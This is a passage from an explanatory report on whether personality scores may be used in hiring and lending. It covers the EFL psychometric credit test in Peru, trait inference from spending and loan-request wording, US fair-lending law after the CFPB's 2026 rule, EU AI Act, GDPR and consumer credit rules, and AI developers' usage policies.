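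She would also have to propose an alternative. A structured interview predicts performance better but costs more. A lower cut-off would narrow the gap but leave the employer with more people to interview. Her best proposal is to score the same answers for conscientiousness. That would cost nothing extra, conscientiousness predicts performance better on average, and Black applicants score slightly higher on it than white applicants do. The employer could answer that averages across all jobs don't apply to sales. Since the Office would side with the employer whenever an alternative's effectiveness is reasonably debatable, she would probably lose.

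If the employer had instead used a chat model to infer sociability from cover letters, she would have a stronger case under either reading. A score that correlates with performance at about 0.05 is hardly better than drawing names at random from the qualified applicants, and a random draw is cheaper and favours no group. But under the Office's reading, she would still have to prove that the score was nearly worthless, and only the employer has the performance data she would need.

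## Does personality predict loan repayment, and may lenders use it?

Lenders usually have a record of how somebody repaid earlier loans, which is better evidence than a personality score. They have turned to personality where that record is missing. Private credit bureaus, which collect repayment histories, covered 7% of Africans and 13% of South Asians, according to The Economist's *Tests of character* (2016). In *Enterprising Psychometrics and Poverty Reduction*, Klinger, Khwaja and del Carpio (2013) estimated that between 310 and 380 million small business owners in emerging markets wanted loans. A bank that can't tell which of them will repay tends to ask for land or a building as security, or to refuse the loan.

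A country can take many years to build up useful credit histories. Psychometric credit scoring, which estimates repayment risk from a test of attitudes, traits or abilities, was meant to produce a score in under an hour.

### The Entrepreneurial Finance Lab test

The Entrepreneurial Finance Lab (EFL), a company run by Bailey Klinger, sold banks such a test, with questions on personality, intelligence and integrity. Applicants might have to say how they would feel about an invitation to the moon, or whether they would save a gold coin they had found, give it to charity or spend it on a holiday. EFL's researchers expected personality and intelligence to affect whether a business would earn enough to repay a loan, and integrity to affect whether the owner would repay when able to.

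Klinger and colleagues tested 1,580 small business owners, most with no more than five employees, to find questions that worked. They compared the answers with the owners' profits and loan defaults, and some traits were related to both. But everyone in the sample already had a loan from one of six lenders, so the study left out the applicants those lenders had refused. Borrowers also have less reason than applicants to give flattering answers.

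The first test by outsiders took place in Peru. In *Psychometrics as a Tool to Improve Credit Information* (2016), Arráiz, Bruhn and Stucchi studied a pilot at the country's fifth-largest commercial bank, which gave the 45-minute EFL test to 1,993 business owners between March 2012 and August 2013. The bank offered a loan to anyone who passed either the EFL test or its usual check, based on a credit bureau score. The loans averaged $3,855. Because the bank lent to people who had failed one of the two checks, the researchers could see how those people repaid. The repayment data came from Peru's banking regulator, which records late payments to any formal lender.

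The table splits the borrowers by whether they had a record with a formal lender. Its figures come from combining the study's estimates.

| Credit record | Passed | Borrowers | Over 90 days late within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | both checks | 523 | 14.5% |
| Yes | bureau check only | 644 | 23.1% |
| Yes | EFL test only | 142 | 43.7% |
| No | both checks | 136 | 20.7% |
| No | bureau check only | 216 | 20.0% |
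| No | EFL test only | 16 | 16.6% |

Among people with a credit record who had passed the bureau check, those who failed the EFL test were clearly more likely to fall badly behind, so the test added some information beyond repayment data. But the correlation between failing the test and falling badly behind was only about 0.11, a little below the uncorrected 0.16 between conscientiousness questionnaires and job performance.

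Using the test as a second hurdle would also have been expensive. The bank would have turned away 644 of its 1,167 approved borrowers with a record, or 55%. About 149 of them fell badly behind and 495 did not, so the bank would have lost more than three good customers for each bad one it avoided. If a good loan earned $400, the extra hurdle would save money only if a badly late loan cost more than about $1,300, a third of the average loan. That is quite possible, but a bank would need to check it against its own losses.

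The EFL test was a poor replacement for the credit bureau check, because past repayment was a much better guide to who would repay. People with poor credit records who passed the test were more than twice as likely to fall badly behind as borrowers the bureau check had approved.

The test was meant mainly for people with no credit record, for whom the evidence is thin. Arráiz and colleagues conclude that the bank could, without adding risk, lend to some of those the bureau check had rejected. But the pilot had only 16 such borrowers. Compared with other borrowers without a record, their rate of serious lateness could plausibly have been anywhere from 26 percentage points lower to 18 points higher. Among people without a record whom the bureau check had approved, failing the EFL test made no detectable difference to repayment, though a sample of 352 could easily miss an effect as large as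 the one among people with a record.

The pilot also widened access less than it might seem. Of the 158 people who got an offer only because of the EFL test, 142 already had a record with a formal lender, and a large share of them had trouble repaying.

The results are harder to interpret because the researchers used scores from a model that may have been trained on some of the same borrowers it was tested on. EFL had built its original model on African data, then built this one to give more weight to the bank's borrowers. The evidence that the test could screen out risky borrowers was weaker with the original model. The score also combined personality with intelligence and integrity, so the pilot can't show how much a trait such as conscientiousness contributed.

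### How a borrower can game the test

A question about a gold coin is harder to fake than "I pay my bills on time" because it has no obviously right answer. EFL also didn't need honest answers, as long as people who later defaulted answered differently from people who repaid. In Pacific Standard's *Can a Test Tell If You're a Good Entrepreneur?*, EFL's Latin America director said, "we measure who they present themselves to be".

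This defence works only while applicants don't know which answers pass. A bank that uses the same questions for thousands of people can't keep them secret for long. An applicant who fails can compare answers with a neighbour who passed, and a loan officer who earns commission has a reason to help. A friend or a chat model can answer the intelligence questions if nobody supervises the test.

If a fifth of the 644 people with a credit record who failed the Peruvian test had learned how to pass it, and were as risky as the others who failed, the rate of serious lateness among those who passed would rise from 14.5% to 16.2%. The rate without the test was 19.3%, so this would remove about a third of the test's benefit. The bank might not notice for a year, until the loans went bad.

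### Traits inferred from spending

A lender can avoid the questionnaire by inferring traits from bank records, which applicants can't easily alter. *Can Psychological Traits Be Inferred From Spending?* (Gladstone, Matz and Lemaire, 2019) used two million spending records from 2,193 people. They were customers of a British money management app who agreed to share their data and filled in a short personality survey, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Your Spending Data May Reveal Aspects of Your Personality*.

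The researchers' model combined many decision trees, each of which sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions about their spending. Its predictions correlated with the Big Five survey answers at 0.15 on average, or 0.21 after a correction for measurement error. The model predicted some narrower traits, such as materialism, more accurately. The study did not measure repayment, so it offers no direct evidence that lenders would gain from using such scores.

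A lender that already holds the bank records has little reason to expect a gain. It would compute the trait score from those records, so the score can't contain any information that the records lack:

chance of default, given the records and the trait score = chance of default, given the records

The lender would do better to train a model to predict default directly from the records. Income, balances and missed payments reveal a good deal about whether somebody can afford a loan, and inferring personality from them first discards most of that information. Tovanich, Centellegher and colleagues, in *Inferring psychological traits from spending categories and dynamic consumption patterns*, built a richer set of measures from the transactions of 1,306 bank customers, including overall spending, which a lender would already use to judge what a customer can afford.

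A practical exception to the equation is a new lender with few past defaults to learn from, which might borrow a trait model trained on other people. Even so, if spending has a correlation of 0.15 with a trait, and the trait predicts seriously late repayment as well as the whole EFL test did, at 0.11, then spending would predict late repayment through that trait at only about 0.02. An ordinary affordability check should predict it much better.

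### The wording of a loan request

*When Words Sweat* (Netzer, Lemaire and Herzenstein, 2019) analysed more than 120,000 loan requests on Prosper, an American website where people lend to one another. Borrowers explained in their own words why they wanted money. Lenders funded 19,446 of the requests, and the study used these to see which words went with default. Borrowers who later defaulted were more likely to mention their family, God or hardship, to plead for help and to write about the short term. Their writing style also resembled that of extraverts and liars.

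Unlike the spending study, this one tested whether the new information added anything to the financial and demographic details that lenders commonly use. The text did improve predictions of default, but the researchers did not show that it did so by revealing character. Somebody who writes about a sick child and unpaid bills is describing circumstances that are likely to make repayment harder, whatever their personality.

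The finding may not hold elsewhere. On German lending sites, spelling errors, text length and emotional keywords had no meaningful link with default. Researchers later tested BERT, an early language model, on about 60,000 notes that loan officers wrote about small businesses. The notes alone predicted default fairly well, but they did not improve the model's predictions once it also had the usual credit data.

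Borrowers can now ask a chatbot to write their loan request, which would remove many of the cues in the text. *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age* simulates this by having ChatGPT rewrite old Prosper requests, and its results depend partly on whether lenders adjust. A lender that keeps using a model trained on text from before chatbots could favor borrowers who use one. American Banker's *Can words used in loan applications reveal creditworthiness?* reported that US lenders made little use of text analysis at the time, and that it was more common in less regulated markets.

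### Admiral and Facebook

Car insurers have no driving record to judge new drivers by, just as banks have no repayment record for people who have never borrowed. In November 2016 the British insurer Admiral planned to offer first-time car owners a discount based on their Facebook posts and likes. Its software would look for signs of conscientiousness, such as short, concrete sentences, lists, and arrangements to meet friends at a set time and place. It would treat heavy use of exclamation marks, or of "always" and "never", as a sign of overconfidence. Drivers had to opt in, and Admiral promised that nobody would pay more because of their posts.

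Facebook blocked Admiral's plan hours before the launch. Its rules barred outside developers from using its data to decide who was eligible for a product or how much interest to charge on a loan. Admiral went ahead with a version that used Facebook only for logging in and checking identity.

Facebook's terms of service had stopped the plan, and Facebook could have changed them. Admiral's promise was also weaker than it sounded, because if careful drivers get a discount and the insurer needs the same total income, everyone else eventually pays more, including people who don't use Facebook. Admiral doesn't appear to have published evidence that writing style predicted accidents better than age, car and postcode did.

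### What US credit law allows

The main US law is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974, which covers both business and consumer loans. It forbids lenders to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or against people who receive public assistance or have used their rights under consumer credit law. It does not list disability, so a loan applicant whose depression lowered a personality score would have to rely on some other law, whereas a job applicant could use the disability rules that cover employers.

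The ECOA doesn't forbid lenders to use personality. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the latest version of the rule that implements the Act, lets a lender consider any information it obtains, with some exceptions, as long as it doesn't use the information to discriminate. The Bureau requires a credit scoring system to meet statistical standards only if the system uses age as a predictive factor. A lender whose system doesn't use age could therefore add an "impulsiveness" score without showing that it predicts repayment.

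Until July 2026, Regulation B had another safeguard, the effects test, which was the credit version of disparate impact. As in hiring, a lender needed a business justification for a practice with unequal results, and could still lose if there was a less harmful alternative. The test would have been a serious obstacle for a trait score computed from bank records, since a rejected borrower could have argued that using the records directly was the better alternative.

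### The rule that removed the effects test

On 22 April 2026, the CFPB published a rule that deleted the effects test and said the ECOA doesn't provide for one. The rule, which took effect on 21 July, also narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, and stopped for-profit lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special lending programmes.

The CFPB relies mainly on the ECOA's wording. In a 2015 housing case, *Inclusive Communities*, the Supreme Court said that discrimination laws cover disparate impact when their text refers to the consequences of actions as well as to motives. Title VII has such language, banning practices that "otherwise adversely affect" workers, but the ECOA bans only discrimination "on the basis of" the listed characteristics. Like the Justice Department on hiring, the CFPB also argues that fear of liability may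 push lenders to take race into account. It worries too that lenders will avoid new methods whose effects they can't predict.

The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) replies in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that regulators and courts accepted disparate impact in lending for 50 years, while Congress amended the Act several times without objecting. Its best evidence is that the Senate committee, in its report on the 1976 version of the Act, told courts to use *Griggs* as a guide. The NCLC also argues that the ECOA's wording matches that in *Griggs*. This argument is less convincing because Title VII has the phrase about adverse effects and the ECOA doesn't.

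The CFPB has a stronger case than the Justice Department had on hiring, because Congress added disparate impact to Title VII in 1991 but never added it to the credit law. But a committee report that names the case to follow is unusually clear evidence of what Congress intended. The Supreme Court has never decided the question. Courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so judges will decide for themselves. In *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig said it was unclear whether courts would agree with the CFPB.

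Two lawsuits are asking courts to strike the rule down:

- On 27 May 2026, two fair housing and lending groups and two consultancies sued in Washington, DC. Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026) reports that they call the rule arbitrary and contrary to the Act, and also challenge the appointment of the CFPB's acting director. In the complaint, *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026), the consultancies say they have already lost work as lenders cut back on fair lending checks. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime.
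- On 29 October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups sued in that state, according to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.

Neither court appears to have ruled by 6 December 2026, so the new rule is in force.

### What survives

Intentional discrimination is still illegal, including the use of a neutral-looking measure as a stand-in for a protected characteristic. Under the new rule, a measure counts as a stand-in only if the lender designs or applies it intending to help or hurt a group. A lender would break the law if it chose an impulsiveness score because it expected the score to exclude Hispanic borrowers, but on the CFPB's reading it probably would not if it chose the score to predict default and later found that it excluded them.

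The words in the Prosper requests show how hard the line could be to draw. A model trained on them might lower a borrower's score for mentioning God, even if its developers never intended to penalise religion. A lender that discovers the pattern and keeps the model is in a much weaker position than one that never knew, which gives a careless lender a reason not to check.

The Fair Housing Act still allows disparate impact claims over mortgages and other loans for buying, improving or borrowing against a home, because the Supreme Court upheld them in *Inclusive Communities*. The federal housing department proposed in January 2026 to repeal its regulation on such claims, but a repeal would not overturn the Court's decision. The Act also covers disability, which gives mortgage applicants a protection that the ECOA does not give car loan applicants.

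State law matters most for credit cards, car loans and personal loans. The NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes, and New York's financial regulator has written to remind lenders that unequal effects may break state law. Some of these state laws and rules are being challenged too. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports the group's argument that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious decisions.

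Borrowers outside those states will mostly have to challenge lenders themselves. Berry (2026), in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, reports that the Federal Trade Commission also stopped bringing disparate-impact claims. A borrower can still sue under the ECOA and ask a judge to reject the CFPB's reading, but usually won't know that other people got different results.

### The notice a refused borrower receives

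The April rule did not change the adverse action notice requirement. A lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and must either give the specific, principal reasons or explain how to get them. *Comment for 1002.9*, the CFPB's official guide to this duty, requires the reasons to describe factors the lender actually considered or scored and to include every main factor. The lender must disclose a factor such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan.

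The duty to give reasons has gaps. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is a sufficient reason. A borrower who asks for one rate and accepts a higher one generally gets no statement of reasons under the ECOA, even if a trait score caused the increase. The Act also gives applicants no right to a second decision.

Suppose a lender refuses a $5,000 personal loan to a nurse. Its model reads her bank records, computes an impulsiveness score, and combines that with her income and debts. The score was the main reason for the refusal. The lender could word the notice in several ways:

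| Reason given | Specific? | Accurate? | Open to correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You did not reach our qualifying score" | No | True but uninformative | No |
| "Impulsiveness" | Arguably | True of the model, doubtful of her | No |
| "Number of purchases between midnight and 5 a.m." | Yes | Yes, if the model counted them | Partly |
| "Low balance before payday in each of the last three months" | Yes | Only if the model scored it | Yes |

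Under Regulation B, a lender can't explain a credit denial just by citing its internal standards or a failed score, according to *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* by America's Credit Unions, a trade association.

"Impulsiveness" is harder to judge, but the better reading is that the lender must name the purchases behind it. The lender could argue that impulsiveness is a factor the model scored, just as "age of automobile" is. But a car's age is a fact about the car, while the impulsiveness score is itself the output of a model, so a notice that cites it comes close to telling the applicant only that she failed a score. The CFPB similarly warned in a 2023 circular that "purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason for cutting somebody's credit. The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in 2025, so a lender should check the circular's status, but the duty to be specific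 is in the Act itself.

The word is also likely to be wrong about her. If spending data predicts impulsiveness as weakly as it predicts the Big Five (a correlation of 0.15), only about 26% of the people the model puts in the most impulsive fifth would belong there by their own questionnaire answers, compared with 20% if people were picked at random. So the notice could accurately report the model's score and still give about three in four recipients a label that their own answers don't support.

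She can't correct the score either, because no document proves that somebody isn't impulsive. If an outside company supplied the score, she might have a right to dispute it under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the law behind the case against Eightfold. That argument is easier to make in lending than in hiring because credit decisions are a core purpose of the Act. She has no such right if the lender computed the score from its own files.

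If a lender tells an applicant that it refused her because of late-night purchases, she can at least reply that she works night shifts and buys her lunch at 2 a.m. The lender doesn't have to listen, but a sensible one would, and might then ask how many other night workers it had refused.

The reason about her balance is the most useful to her, because she can check her balance against her statements and improve it within a few months. But the lender may not give that reason merely because it sounds better. To give it, the lender would have to build a model that scores balances directly, and that model would not need an estimate of her character.

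## What do European rules allow?

A lender in the European Union has much less freedom than an American lender to refuse the nurse a loan because of an impulsiveness score. The EU's AI Act, a regulation from 2024, bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for others. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts automated decisions about people, and a new directive limits what lenders may consider before making a consumer loan. No EU court appears to have ruled on how the AI Act applies to personality scores, so employers and lenders have to rely on its wording and the European Commission's interpretation of it.

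### The ban on social scoring

The AI Act's original bans have applied since 2 February 2025. One of them concerns social scoring, which means using AI to evaluate or classify people over a period of time from their social behaviour or from "known, inferred or predicted personal or personality characteristics". An inferred personality score fits that wording. But it is illegal only if it leads, or could lead, to one of two kinds of bad treatment:

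- The person fares worse in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from.
- The treatment is unjustified, or disproportionate to the person's social behaviour.

Either one is enough for the ban to apply. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explains that the score can be a number, a ranking or a label, and that the ban covers private companies as well as governments. The ban still applies when a human makes the final decision, if the AI's score played a sufficiently important part. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, notes that the guidelines are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle what the Act means.

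The Commission's examples of illegal scoring include a credit agency that judges home loan applicants on unrelated personal characteristics, and a public employment agency that scores jobseekers partly on marital status and addiction. Credit scores based on income and expenses are legal. Car insurers may also charge a higher premium to a driver whose in-car device records speeding, if the increase is proportionate to the risk.

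Admiral's plan to look for careful drivers on Facebook would be much harder to defend in the EU today. Drivers wrote those posts for their friends, and the posts don't record any driving. Offering only discounts wouldn't necessarily help, because the Commission says the ban may cover rewards too.

The most disputable word in the ban is "unrelated". The Commission considers whether the data has an apparent connection to the purpose and what people would reasonably expect. I think this is the better reading, but no court has confirmed it yet. A company could instead argue that any data that predicts repayment or good work is related to it, which would leave this half of the ban with little effect.

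The highest fine for a banned practice is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a copy of the amended text. The limit is the higher of the two for large companies and the lower for small ones. A bank with a turnover of €2 billion could therefore be fined up to €140 million, and a recruitment agency with a turnover of €5 million up to €350,000.

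### Emotions and traits

The Act also bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission applies this ban to recruitment, because employers have power over job candidates too.

The Commission limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing, so software that infers emotions from written text falls outside it. The ban itself doesn't mention biometric data. The Commission takes this limit from the Act's separate definition of an emotion recognition system, which is a reasonable way to keep the rules consistent. But a court could read the ban literally, and using a chat model to detect anger in a cover letter would then be illegal.

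Personality traits are not among the Act's examples of emotions, which include happiness, anger and shame. Traits are supposed to last, unlike emotions, so a conscientiousness score is not an emotion. But software may still infer emotions in order to score a trait. The Commission says that detecting a smile is not emotion recognition, but inferring from it that somebody is happy is. The video models that Hickman and colleagues built gave higher extraversion scores for more varied smiling without inferring whether anyone was happy, and a vendor could defend a similar product on that ground. The software in the US lawsuit against CVS allegedly labelled emotions, which would bar an EU employer from using it on candidates.

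Emotional stability is the hardest trait to classify under the ban on inferring emotions. The Commission treats detecting anxiousness from someone's eye movements as inferring an emotion, and warns companies not to get round the ban by calling an emotion an attitude. Scoring someone's tendency to be anxious from a video could therefore count as inferring an emotion. Vendors that stopped analysing faces and voices and now score only the transcript are less likely to break the ban.

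### Why hiring and credit tools are high-risk

AI that the Act doesn't ban may still be "high-risk", which means it is legal if the companies involved meet certain duties. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include recruiting or selecting people, such as by filtering applications or evaluating candidates, and evaluating a person's creditworthiness, except to detect fraud.

The Act lets a provider (the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name) exempt a listed system that does only minor jobs of four kinds: performing a narrow procedural task, improving work that a person has already finished, spotting departures from past decisions, and preparing for an assessment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret these narrowly. Software that files documents into folders can qualify, but software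 that scores or ranks them generally can't. Having a person make the final decision doesn't change a system's class.

A system that profiles people can't use the exemption. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the GDPR, which defines it as automated processing of personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as reliability, behaviour or performance at work. Scoring someone's personality fits this definition. This is as settled as it can be without a ruling, because it comes from the Act itself, not the draft guidelines.

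A publisher that scores a traditional questionnaire by adding up ten answers with a fixed key probably has no duties under the Act, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules people wrote. The GDPR still applies to the answers.

For high-risk systems, the Act divides the duties between the provider and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system:

- The provider has to manage risks, check the training data for bias, document the system, keep records, design it so that people can oversee it, and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy.
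- The deployer has to follow the instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, use relevant data, keep the system's logs and tell applicants or borrowers that it is using the system.
- A lender must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first using a credit scoring system. Private employers generally don't have to.

The Act's accuracy duty leaves open whether a vendor must show that its personality scores predict job performance. A vendor could show that its agreeableness scores match a questionnaire without showing that agreeable people do the job better. The Act measures performance against a system's intended purpose, so a vendor that sells its scores for choosing staff should need evidence about the job. No authority or court appears to have confirmed this.

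None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities. It left the bans on social scoring and emotion inference in force.

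The amendment also helps employers and lenders check for bias. The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to organisations that use the systems. An employer could compare scores for applicants with and without a particular disability, if enough applicants disclose it.

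### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The GDPR applies regardless of the AI Act's timetable. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. The regulation's examples are online recruitment without human intervention and the automatic refusal of online credit applications. A company can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person contest the decision and have a human review it.

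Credit bureaus used to say that they only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The Court of Justice rejected this defence in *SCHUFA* (2023). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. When the person asked how SCHUFA had weighted the data, the bureau cited trade secrecy. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the bureau would have no duty to explain the score, and the lender would be unable to explain it.

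The same reasoning should apply to a vendor whose customers reject nearly everyone with a low personality score. It is less clear whether it applies when a recruiter gives the score some weight but also reads the application, because the Court didn't say how much reliance is too much.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A mathematical formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how different data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to a regulator or court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

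This gives a refused borrower in the EU more information than an American adverse action notice, which can name a factor without explaining how it affected the decision. The standard is also hard for a chat model to meet. A model asked why it gave a letter 2 out of 5 will produce a plausible reason, but that reason may not be what led to the score. The recruiter could get better evidence by changing one part of the letter at a time and having the model score it again.

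These rules may change. In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision.

### The UK regulator's audit

The UK is outside the AI Act but kept its own version of the GDPR. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed that law's rule on automated decisions. It allows most automated decisions if the company informs people and lets them contest the result and ask for a human to step in. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data.

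The best official evidence on how recruitment software handles personal data comes from audits of developers and providers by the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) between August 2023 and May 2024. The auditors made 296 recommendations, according to Hunton's *UK ICO publishes report on audit of AI recruitment tools*, and found shortcomings including a lack of accuracy testing and unnecessary data collection. The ICO (2024) says the companies accepted all the recommendations at least in part.

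BCLP's *AI Tools in Recruitment* (2024) reports that some AI recruitment tools inferred applicants' gender and ethnicity from their names, which the ICO considered unfair. Such guesses are also a poor basis for checking bias, because they will put some people in the wrong group.

The ICO's audits were voluntary, so the worst vendors may not have taken part. The audits also excluded generative AI and tools that process biometric data, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO audit on AI recruitment tools*. They therefore provide little evidence about chat models or video analysis. In 2025 the ICO made automated decisions in recruitment one of its priorities.

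### What a lender may look at

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023). Lenders must use relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances to judge whether a consumer can repay. They may not use sensitive data, such as health records, or treat social networks as an outside source of information. They must also verify this information, where necessary against independent documents, according to the text published by Lawplayer.

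A personality questionnaire would probably not meet this test, because impulsiveness is not a financial circumstance and no document can verify it. A trait score computed from bank records is a closer case. The records are financial information, but the score is a judgment about character, so a court might allow the use of the records but not the score.

Borrowers also have the right to ask for human intervention, an explanation and a review of the decision whenever the credit check involves automated processing. This is wider than Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers only decisions based solely on automated processing.

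The directive works through national laws, as the Library of Congress' *European Union* (2023) explains, so a borrower in a country that hasn't yet passed one may not be able to rely on it against a private lender. It also doesn't cover business loans, which the Entrepreneurial Finance Lab test was for. The AI Act has a similar gap. Under the draft guidelines, software that assesses an owner who is backing their company's loan is not high-risk, because the company is the main beneficiary.

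### Ranking applicants by agreeableness

Suppose the recruiter with forty cover letters works in Spain, asks a chat model to rank the applicants by agreeableness and reads only the top ten letters. The social scoring ban probably doesn't apply, because the applicants wrote the letters for this job and the Commission says one-off grading in a specific context shouldn't normally count as evaluation over time. The ban could well apply if the recruiter added ten years of each applicant's social media posts. On the Commission's reading, the emotion ban doesn't cover the letters because they contain no biometric data.

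The immediate problem is the GDPR, which generally bans significant decisions made by software alone. The ranking by itself rejects the bottom thirty applicants, so the recruiter needs one of the ban's three exceptions. EU regulators' 2018 guidelines on profiling accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applicants may need software to sift them, but a recruiter with forty letters doesn't. Consent is a weak basis because applicants may fear that they won't get the job if they refuse.

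The recruiter could avoid Article 22 by reading all forty letters and giving the ranking little weight. But the GDPR also requires personal data to be relevant to the purpose it is used for. A chat model's agreeableness and emotional stability scores would each rank a pair of applicants correctly about 50.5% of the time, barely better than chance. It is hard to see how such scores are relevant to the recruiter's choice.

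The AI Act classifies a system by the purpose its provider intended, and the developer of a general chat model may never have offered it for hiring. But from December 2027, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A literal reading of this rule could make the recruiter responsible for technical documentation and bias checks on a model somebody else built, because of one typed request. A court might decide that a single request doesn't change a system's purpose. Until then, an employer that makes such requests regularly runs a greater risk than one that does so once.

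### Scoring a borrower's posts

Suppose a German lender asks an applicant for a €5,000 consumer loan to link a social media account. Its software reads several years of posts, infers conscientiousness and refuses people with low scores. The Consumer Credit Directive is the clearest obstacle, because the Commission reads it as barring lenders from getting information from social networks. The lender might argue that the posts came from the borrower and not an outside source, but posts about holidays and friends are still not information about the borrower's finances.

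The social scoring ban probably applies too, because the posts cover several years, the software infers a personality characteristic from them, and the borrower wrote them in a context unrelated to credit. Following consumer credit law can help a lender show that its scoring is legitimate, but this lender isn't following it. If the software refuses people without human involvement, the lender also needs an exception under Article 22. An outside company that supplied the score could also be responsible under *SCHUFA*.

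The answer is less certain for text that people write to borrow money. Netzer and colleagues found that the wording of loan requests on Prosper helped predict default. An EU lender that scored such requests would have a good argument that the context was related, because borrowers write them for lenders to read. It would still have to show that mentioning God or a sick relative is information about someone's finances.

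## What do AI developers' rules say, and what do models do when asked?

The recruiter with forty cover letters has to follow the chat model developer's rules as well as the law. Developers publish usage policies that tell customers what they may do with a model, and some also publicly describe how they want the model to behave. OpenAI's usage policy appears to ban scoring applicants for conscientiousness. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, allows it on conditions, and Google's policy doesn't mention personality. But usage policies apply to customers, so a model may still produce scores that its developer forbids people to request.

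### Three usage policies

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November 2026 and Anthropic's *Usage Policy* on 12 November. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) dates from December 2024.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring and credit | Bans automating high-stakes actions without human review | Requires a qualified person to review each recommendation | Bans automated decisions that harm people's rights without human supervision |
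| Classifying people by traits | Bans it | Bans scoring trustworthiness or social behaviour without notice or consent | No rule |
| Inferring emotion | Bans it at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | Bans it everywhere, with the same exceptions | No rule |
| Telling the person about the AI | No rule | Requires it | No rule |

OpenAI forbids the "evaluation or classification of individuals" based on their personal traits, and gives profiling as an example. Ranking applicants by conscientiousness fits that description. Some related bans, such as the one on facial recognition databases, apply only when people haven't consented. This one has no such condition, so the ranking would be forbidden even if the forty applicants agreed to it. Human review wouldn't make it allowed either, because OpenAI mentions review only in a separate rule on high-stakes actions. An employer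 could use ChatGPT to check CVs for a required qualification, if a person reviews the result, but not to score applicants' characters.

The ban resembles the EU's ban on social scoring but goes further. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act’s Prohibited Practices Requirements* includes the EU's conditions about unrelated contexts and disproportionate treatment. The usage policy leaves them out and isn't limited to Europe. Read literally, the policy would even stop someone from asking ChatGPT for a Big Five profile based on their own diary, which OpenAI presumably doesn't intend. The word "profiling" makes it hard to argue that the policy covers only EU-style social scoring, though that may have been what OpenAI meant.

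OpenAI also bans using someone's traits alone to predict whether they will commit a crime. A shop that asked a model to predict which applicants would steal, as some integrity tests try to do, would probably break this rule too.

Anthropic classes screening, ranking or rejecting job candidates and assessing creditworthiness as "high-risk" recommendations. A qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must review it before anyone acts on it, and Anthropic's customer must tell the applicant that AI was involved. Anthropic waives the review for some decisions wholly in a person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim, but its list of exceptions doesn't include loan approvals, so a bank would need somebody to review those as well as refusals.

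A recruiter who asked Claude to rate applicants' honesty would also be subject to Anthropic's rule on trustworthiness scores, but could comply by notifying the applicants. It is unclear whether a conscientiousness score counts as a trustworthiness score. Asking Claude to flag applicants who seem depressed is more serious, because Anthropic classes assessing a mental health condition as a medical recommendation, which an ordinary recruiter probably wouldn't be qualified to review.

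OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules on emotion look stricter than the European Commission's reading of EU law because neither company limits its rules to biometric data. Both therefore appear to forbid detecting anger in a cover letter, though OpenAI's rule applies to "the workplace", which may not include job applicants. Neither company explains whether emotional stability, a lasting trait, counts as an emotion.

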